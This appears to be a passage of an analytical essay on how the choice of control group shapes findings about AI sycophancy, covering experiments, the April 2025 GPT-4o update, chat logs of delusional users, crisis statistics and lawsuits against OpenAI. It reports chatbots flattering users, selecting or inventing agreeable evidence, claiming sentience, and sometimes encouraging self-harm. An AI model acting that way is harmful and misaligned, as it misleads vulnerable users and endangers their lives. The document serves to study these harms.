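Conlon and Schwardmann then measured polarization, which they define as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 SD. The standard assistant moved each side about 0.1 SD towards the other, narrowing the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors were also 0.12 SD smaller. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap.

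The more sycophantic assistant supported the user's leaning in 77% of its arguments. With this assistant, the gap was 0.03 SD narrower than with no chat, a difference indistinguishable from zero, but 0.18 SD wider than with the standard assistant. An analyst studying the same conversations would therefore report that strong sycophancy had no polarizing effect if the baseline were no chat, but a clear one if it were the standard assistant.

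The 0.22 SD may overstate how much people reconsidered. In tasks with two options, anything that makes choices more random also brings the groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 SD. A narrower gap also isn't always an improvement. If a woman wants to give a stranger most of her $3 and an assistant talks her into giving less, she moves towards the average but doesn't necessarily make a better decision.

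### The standard assistant against unbiased evidence

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a guessing game based on a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and said how confident they were. After each of the first two guesses, an assistant built on GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers that followed the rule. The researchers randomly varied how the assistant chose those numbers.

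| How the assistant behaved | People who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gave sets from a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Chose sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person's thinking, with no instruction on which sets to choose | 11.8% |
| Chose sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Standard assistant | 5.9% |

Suppose someone guesses that the numbers go up by two. If the assistant offers 8-10-12, the guess seems right, although the set also fits the true rule. A set like 2-8-14 would expose the mistake. On a 0-to-100 scale, confidence rose 5 points with the standard assistant and fell 57 with random sets.

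People in the random group were more likely to quit: 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sets fitted their guesses. These dropouts make the confidence figures less reliable, but they can't explain the difference in discovery. Even if everyone missing from the random group had failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule.

### How much the baseline explains

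Conlon and Schwardmann had no group that received unbiased evidence, and their results suggest that the standard assistant improves judgment. Batista and Griffiths had no group that worked without an assistant, and their results suggest that it badly impairs judgment. Both results could hold in a single experiment. For example, if 3% of people would find the number rule without an assistant, the standard assistant would have doubled the success rate to about 6%, while still leaving it 24 points below the rate with random sets.

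Random sets are also a much more demanding baseline than no chat, because whoever wrote the list knew the rule. Nobody can write such a list for a woman wondering whether to leave her husband.

The decision tasks allow a rough estimate of what an even-handed assistant might have done. Across those tasks and both assistants, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 SD less narrowing of the gap. If that relationship is causal and linear, cutting the standard assistant's share of supporting arguments from 62% to 50% would have narrowed the gap by a further 0.13 SD. The standard assistant would then have been better than no assistant but worse than an even-handed one.

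The choice of baseline can therefore explain the opposite verdicts, since in all the studies one-sided evidence kept people closer to where they started. How much harm this does probably depends on the task. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the assistant's arguments still went against the user's leaning, so many users heard something they had overlooked. In the number game, a set that fits a wrong guess gives the user no reason to doubt it.

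Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much narrowing in objective tasks as in subjective ones, so the difference doesn't seem to be simply that the number game has a right answer. Measuring how much the task matters would require running both kinds of task with both baselines.

It is also unclear whether sycophancy caused the poor result in the number game, since the assistant that praised people did no worse than the standard one. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on user ratings may be responsible, but also that the model may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit it, or continued the pattern. The 5.9% is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of the standard assistant than about the effect of training it for approval.

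### How evidence chosen to agree misleads a rational user

Users don't have to be gullible or biased for this to go wrong. Batista and Griffiths show why with a user who follows Bayes' rule, which says how a rational person should revise beliefs in the light of evidence. For each hypothesis h and new piece of evidence d,

new belief in h ∝ p(d | h) × old belief in h

where p(d | h) is how likely the evidence would be if h were true. The beliefs are then rescaled to add up to 1.

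An honest source draws its evidence from the world as it is. Over many exchanges, the user comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts that evidence, which is the true one if the user has considered it. A sycophantic source draws its evidence as if h*, the hypothesis the user has just voiced, were true. The user doesn't know this and revises their beliefs as they would with an honest source.

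If users voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it (someone who is 60% sure voices it 60% of the time), Batista and Griffiths prove that

average new belief in h = old belief in h

Suppose a man is 60% sure that milk is making him ill, when it isn't. He gets a piece of evidence that points to milk 80% of the time if milk is to blame and 20% of the time if it isn't. Evidence pointing to milk would raise his belief to 86%, and evidence pointing away would lower it to 27%.

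An honest source would give him evidence pointing to milk only 20% of the time, because milk is not the cause, and his average belief would fall to 39%. A sycophantic source would do so 56% of the time, averaged over what he might say, and his average belief would stay at 60%. His actual belief, though, would move to either 86% or 27%, and if the source kept supporting the view he had voiced, he would grow more and more certain of it.

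Compared with no chat, the sycophantic source leaves the average belief unchanged but makes individuals overconfident. The man also misses an expected 21 points of correction that an honest source would have given him.

The result depends on how users choose what to say. If the man always voiced the view he thought more likely, he would always blame milk, and his average belief after one exchange would rise to 74%. The proof also assumes that the assistant draws all its evidence from the user's own hypothesis, which makes it more one-sided than the standard assistant in the decision tasks.

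### Separating flattery from falsehood in a simulation

A sycophantic assistant may invent evidence as well as select it, so an experimenter measuring the effect of agreement must separate the two. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulation with two control chatbots.

The simulated user is trying to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. A conversation has 100 rounds. In each round:

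1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each answer as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the report is honest and the choice random.

The impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. The sycophantic one reports whatever most supports the opinion the user just voiced, true or not. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a spiral as "catastrophic" when the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

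Spirals almost never happened with the impartial chatbot (π = 0). They happened in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one, and even π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than π = 0.

The second control chatbot made up its replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, so hallucination (inventing false claims) alone can cause them. The sycophantic chatbot caused more spirals at every level of π above 0.

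The rules of the simulation allow a rough estimate of how much each part contributes when no reply is honest. Every reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, up or down, so the user reaches 99% certainty of the wrong answer once the replies favoring it outnumber the others by 12. This happens in under 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, about 23% with one that invents evidence at random, and 50% with the sycophantic one. Of the 49-percentage-point difference between the impartial and sycophantic chatbots, about 22 points therefore come from replacing evidence with invention and 27 from fitting the invention to the user. An analyst with only the impartial control would have attributed all 49 to sycophancy.

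Chandra and colleagues also tested a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true evidence but picks whichever piece suits the user better. The impartial chatbot is also truthful, so the difference between the two comes entirely from how they select evidence. Spirals were less common than with invented evidence, but still became more common as π rose.

Warned users, who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much, had far fewer spirals than unwarned users. Spirals were still more common than with the impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became easy to detect. The truthful sycophant fooled warned users more often than the inventive one, which Chandra and colleagues think is because selective facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

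A simulation can show that perfectly rational people could spiral, but not how many real users do. The simulated user has nobody else to ask, whereas a real one may have a doctor or a sceptical sister. Without the chatbot, the simulated user would stay 50% confident. Compared with that baseline, most simulated users of a slightly sycophantic chatbot end up nearer the truth, while a few become certain of something false. The average can't show this harm, just as it couldn't for the two medical treatments with equal survival rates.

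### Control groups that disagree with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how sycophantic assistants are by comparing their answers with people's. Across 11 models, the assistants affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they were in the wrong and other users said yes. The assistants sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict.

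The human answers in the wider comparison came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. A friend might well have been gentler than either, so the 49% doesn't necessarily measure the excess over what a user would otherwise have heard.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how the affirmation affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

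The control group did not get an impartial assistant. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1-point difference is therefore

(sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − opposed)

and the experiment can't show how large each part is. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knew which participants were in the wrong. Some of those in the control group may have ended up apologizing for things that weren't their fault. The other two experiments are clearer on this point, because participants imagined themselves in situations where Reddit users had found the person to be at fault.

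*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The first had four groups, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had no special instructions for one group, was told to validate participants' views for another, and was told to question them for the third, as an opposed control. The fourth group talked with a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. For some purposes, this is a better control than no chat, because these participants also spend a few minutes with a chatbot.

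*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Prithvi Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating assistant made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Comparing the two assistants directly would have given a difference of almost 5 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. The assistant with no special instructions did not significantly change extremity. This fits the finding from the decision tasks that ordinary assistants don't polarize people compared with no chat, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

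In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. An experiment that varies only the assistant's warmth may therefore miss most of the effect on beliefs.

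### Neutral assistants and the standard one

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) avoids the problem of an opposed control by using a neutral assistant. This assistant had the same tone as the sycophantic one but presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and Lee also worked on this experiment. The result suggests that opposition may account for some of the effect in their earlier study, although the two studies asked participants different questions.

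Most experiments on assistants involve a single sitting, but Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one that lasted three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the assistant, but they did not spend less time with other people.

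The headline results use the neutral assistant as the baseline, so the difference of 0.19 points could mean that the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. Only a comparison with the group that had no assistant can show which happened.

The choice of control also changed the result for certainty. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the sycophantic assistant had made people more certain, when the challenging one may have made people less certain.

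A neutral assistant is a suitable baseline for questions about how to handle a difficult brother, where several views may be reasonable. It is a bad baseline for a question like whether vaccines cause autism, because presenting both sides as equally good would mislead the user and make a sycophantic assistant look better by comparison.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the standard assistant with an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, and with mildly and strongly sycophantic versions. All four used GPT-5.4-mini. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the standard one 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

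Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but the objective assistant was more likely than the standard one to reduce their confidence. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

In the accuracy test, the standard assistant gave in to pressure far more often than the objective one. The standard assistant, like the previous version of a product, therefore can't serve as the only baseline.

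None of these control groups isolates the effect of the training objective. The researchers used instructions to make assistants more or less sycophantic, so the experiments measure how agreement affects people but not how much of that agreement comes from training on users' approval. The closest equivalent of a feed with a different objective would be the same model trained without rewards for approval. An experiment comparing this model, the standard assistant and no chat could measure both the effect of the objective and whether people are better off with the assistant than without it.

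### Whether users want more sycophancy

If people prefer a sycophantic assistant, its maker can say it is giving them what they want. The evidence on whether they do seems to conflict, largely because researchers offered people different alternatives.

| Study | Versions compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic and opposed | In the live chats, people rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again |
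| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic and disagreeable | People preferred and chose the sycophantic version |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | After trying all three, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, standard, mildly and strongly sycophantic | People found the objective version least respectful and satisfying, and rated the other three about the same |
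| Conlon and Schwardmann | Standard and more sycophantic | People slightly preferred the standard version |

All five results would fit a pattern in which people dislike an assistant that opposes or corrects them, and approve of it more as it agrees more, until its agreement reaches roughly the standard assistant's level and approval levels off. The sycophantic version in the live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. Users' preference for it over a version that opposed them is therefore evidence that people like the current level of agreement, not that they want more.

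Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether people want more sycophancy. After each chat, they asked participants whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision, and they carried out a few of the choices to give participants a reason to answer honestly. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to keep the more sycophantic version, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level. They also rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, so they did notice differences between chatbots.

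Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and sycophancy has not risen significantly since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much sycophancy as users like. That would explain the flat trend, but so would companies restraining themselves after complaints. Users seemed to like the GPT-4o update in OpenAI's own test, which is a reason to doubt that demand for sycophancy always levels off at what the standard assistant provides.

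The subject of the conversation may matter too. A counterargument is clearly useful to people deciding how to divide a sum of money, but people describing a quarrel with a partner may mainly want sympathy. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The study didn't offer a standard assistant, however, so it can't show whether people with personal problems want more agreement than they already get.

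Average demand could also hide a problem if the most easily led people used assistants most. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign of this. The standard assistant narrowed the gap between opposite leanings more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. Participants were also more interested in consulting it about complex questions and questions with a right answer than about moral ones. But the study's tasks did not include the deeply personal beliefs at issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where someone's identity or self-image is involved.

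## Deployed assistants and individual cases

In the laboratory experiments on sycophancy, researchers changed an assistant's instructions but not its training. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training for the sycophantic update of April 2025, so that episode is closer than most evidence to a test of an assistant's objective.

### The GPT-4o update as an experiment

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, kept the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users. Users preferred the responses from one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

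OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to make HH less sycophantic, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, GG.

We can learn more about an objective by comparing HH with GG than by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one. HH and GG were versions of the same product, and the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal changed the quantity that training increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that later examined HH blamed its training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

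However, OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. HH minus GG therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes.

Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require comparing at least one more version, and the result could depend on which one. Suppose that 20% of replies are flattering in GG, 24% in GG with only the thumbs signal added, 23% in HH without the signal, and 40% in HH. The signal would then raise the rate by 4 points when added alone, but by 17 points when added to the other changes. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

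The user tests also did not measure the outcomes that matter for a harm claim. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy, and its user data could not have shown whether HH left anyone more deluded or more distressed.

Accounts differ on how much warning OpenAI had. The company says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

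GG is also a poor standard for safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further than GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. A comparison with GG therefore leaves out earlier harm. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before HH came out.

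### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people's conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Some volunteered through a survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

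A language model labeled the 391,562 messages. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one person that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2%, it presented itself as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In a check, the labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the percentages based on them are approximate.

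The logs are good evidence of what chatbots told these 19 people. They can't show how much difference those messages made, because everyone studied had delusions and the study had no comparison group.

A useful comparison group would be heavy users of the same chatbot who came to no harm. If 37.5% of the messages they received also ascribed grand significance to the user, such messages alone would not explain why other users came to harm. If the figure were 5%, the messages would be a more plausible cause, although delusional users might prompt more of them. A claim of harm also requires a comparison with similarly vulnerable people who used a different assistant or none.

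The same difficulty affects the study's finding about engagement. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Moore and colleagues say that romantic talk may keep people chatting, or that people who are already absorbed may be more likely to start it.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to study who was influencing whom in logs from 19 people, collected in the same way. In their model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence fades with each turn. For the user's next message,

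log-odds of a delusional message = usual level + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own

A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs significantly worse. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

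That last result complicates the case for blaming the objective. A chatbot's tendency to stick to what it has already written doesn't necessarily come from the reward for approval, so removing that reward might leave much of the problem in place.

Timing is also weaker evidence than an experiment. A man entering a manic episode might write slightly odd messages that the labels miss, get odd replies, and then write plainly delusional messages. The replies would predict his decline even if he would have declined without them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that deliberately exposing people to such conversations would be unethical.

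### Replaying the conversations with other assistants

Researchers can safely give a different assistant the same conversation and see what it writes. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval* with 589 excerpts from 18 of these users. They measured several kinds of behaviour, including a delusional category that covers endorsing delusions, claiming sentience or impossible abilities, and talking about awakening.

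| Source of the replies | Rate of delusional behaviour | GPT-4o's excess over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original conversations | 86.2% | Not a fair comparison |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model | 32.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model | 15.6% | 34.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model | 64.1% | −13.8 points |

The first two rows differ mainly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. If you keep only the dice that came up six and roll them again, most will show something else. The rows also differ because other models wrote some of the original replies. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original conversations gives a drop of 70.6 points, about twice the drop measured from GPT-4o's second attempt.

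In the other rows, the verdict on GPT-4o depends heavily on the alternative. GPT-4o looks worse than OpenAI's older model, but a user who had chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro instead might have received even more delusional replies. The comparison with Gemini doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a competitor's faults are no better as a default baseline than industry practice.

The researchers tested one reply at a time and returned to the original transcript after each test, so *DelusionEval* can't show where a whole conversation with another assistant would have led. The tested models also inherited a history that another chatbot had helped write, and this history affected their replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. No user read the new replies, so the test measures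 what assistants write rather than whether anyone is worse off.

### Why a count of users in crisis is not an excess

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these figures correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

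Some of the 560,000 are probably false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the total. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures greatly.

Even a perfect count would include people whose crises had nothing to do with ChatGPT. To find the excess, one has to subtract the number who would have been in crisis that week without it:

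excess = rate among users − rate the same people would have had without the assistant

Suppose the true rate of crisis among users is 7 per 10,000 a week, or 560,000 people. The number of crises attributable to ChatGPT depends on what the rate would have been without it. If the rate would have been 6, the excess is 1 per 10,000, or 80,000 people a week. If it would have been 7, there is no excess, and if it would have been 8, ChatGPT is preventing crises on balance.

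OpenAI gave no comparison rate, and the available population figures don't measure what OpenAI measured. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That is at least 70 times OpenAI's 0.07%, but it describes a lasting tendency rather than an emergency visible in one week's messages. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. That figure covers a whole year and includes people who never told anyone, so it can't be subtracted from a weekly count of conversations either.

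ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population. People in distress may open a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake, and may tell it things they haven't told their friends. Both behaviors would raise the count without the chatbot causing any distress. But the count also leaves out people who are too ill to type or who have died.

News reports have a similar limitation. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody knows what fraction of such cases the reporters found, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies in such conversations by at least 65%, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many crises the update prevented.

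### The probability of necessity

A lawsuit about one person usually starts after the harm has happened. The relevant quantity is then the probability of necessity (PN), which Richens and colleagues write as

PN = P(Y without X = no | X = yes, Y = yes)

Here X means the person used the assistant, and Y means the crisis occurred. "Y without X" is whether the same person would have had the crisis without the assistant. A PN of 0 means the crisis would have happened anyway, and a PN of 1 means it would not have. Data alone generally can't determine PN, but a randomized experiment can narrow the range of possible values.

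Suppose such an experiment finds 3 crises per 10,000 people with the assistant and 2 per 10,000 without. We can sort people by how they would fare in each group. Some would have a crisis either way, some only with the assistant and some only without it, while nearly everyone would have none. The first two kinds must add up to 3, and the first and third must add up to 2. That leaves many possibilities, including these:

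| Crisis either way | Crisis only with the assistant | Crisis only without it | PN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The experiment gives the same result in every row. In the top row, the assistant causes one of the three crises among its users and prevents none. In the bottom row, it causes all three and prevents two others. The share of crises among its users that the assistant caused therefore lies between one third and 1.

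In general, if p₁ is the rate with the assistant and p₀ the rate without it,

max{0, (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁}

The upper bound exists because the assistant can only cause a crisis in someone who would otherwise have been fine. In the example, 9,998 people in every 10,000 would have been fine without the assistant, so it could have caused all three crises. For rare harms, the upper bound is almost always 1.

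If the crisis rates with and without the assistant are fixed, each additional crisis it prevents implies an additional one it caused. Evidence that the assistant saves some users therefore makes it more likely that it harmed the user who is suing the company.

An average effect of zero doesn't rule out that the assistant caused a particular user's crisis, nor is it evidence that it did. If there are 3 crises per 10,000 users both with and without the assistant, the assistant might have caused none, or it might have caused three and prevented three others, so the probability of necessity (PN) could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same range is possible if the assistant lowers the rate from 4 to 3. Like the drug that saves some patients and kills others, the assistant may be good for users as a whole and still have seriously harmed one of them.

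These bounds assume that the measured rates are exact, but an experiment would need about 390,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 3 per 10,000. The bounds also apply only to people like those in the experiment, and someone who sought out an assistant during a crisis may be quite different.

Facts about the person can narrow the range. Suppose that one person in ten is prone to delusions, and that the assistant raises the rate in this group from 6.5 to 16.5 per 10,000 while the rate for everyone else stays at 1.5. The overall rates are still 2 and 3. The lower bound is now 10 ÷ 16.5, or 61%, for a user prone to delusions and 0 for anyone else. The case against the assistant is therefore stronger for users prone to delusions, even though they were already more likely than others to have a crisis without it.

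### "It would have happened anyway" in court

American courts usually start from the but-for test. In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which corresponds roughly to a PN above one half. With rates of 3 and 2, the experiment alone can't show whether PN is above one half, because it only places PN between one third and 1. If the rate with the assistant were more than twice the rate without it, the lower bound would exceed one half.

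Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California, which uses a differently worded test. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 state supreme court decision, for the rule that a negligent defendant must have been a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. The jury in the Los Angeles trial of Meta and Google had to apply the same test.

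Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A chatbot company therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that a teenager's depression or family troubles also contributed. It can still argue that the harm would have happened anyway, because under an optional sentence in the instructions, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts make an exception when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, so two chatbot companies in that position could not both escape liability by blaming each other.

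Courts generally hold that defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a company can't escape liability by showing that the same replies wouldn't have harmed a healthier user. But if the user already had a condition, the company normally owes compensation only for making it worse. The man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions would therefore have to show how much it worsened them.

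Jurors can estimate how a plaintiff would have fared without the apps only if they hear about the rest of the plaintiff's life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should learn of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence is relevant to the estimate, but it may also lead jurors to stop looking for other causes, even though violence at home could make a teenager both more susceptible to an app and more unhappy without it.

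### The suits over deaths

Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including one by Raine's parents (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July the number was about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Five new private complaints followed in one week of October, alongside those of the eight states (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

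Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, reports that his parents claim wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT guided him in preparing a method of suicide and offered to help him write a note. In their complaint, which Daily Journal quotes, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

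OpenAI replied in a court filing, quoted by ThePrint, that a full reading of Raine's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it that people around him had ignored his cries for help. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

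His history is only weak evidence that he would have died anyway. He had lived with those risk factors for years, and most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. A court would also have to consider whether he would have died that month or much later, if at all.

How much the 100 referrals matter depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no ChatGPT, the referrals disappear along with the alleged help, and jurors have to weigh one against the other. If the baseline is a ChatGPT that made the same referrals but refused to discuss methods, the referrals cancel out. The second baseline fits the parents' claim about design better, but using it shows little about the training objective, since OpenAI could have added such a refusal without changing what the model was trained to maximize.

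The same conversations can also raise more than one causal question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. A state suit concerns her death, and a federal suit concerns his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, partly because he doubted that the state case would resolve it.

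In The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg explains that causing Soelberg's suicide is "not necessarily coextensive" with causing his mother's death. A different assistant might have left Soelberg suicidal but not afraid of his mother. Or he might have killed himself only because he had killed her, so whatever caused her death would also have caused his.

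Some of OpenAI's defences don't dispute the counterfactual. A woman is suing the company over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If a court accepts that, the company can win even if the shooting would not have happened without ChatGPT.

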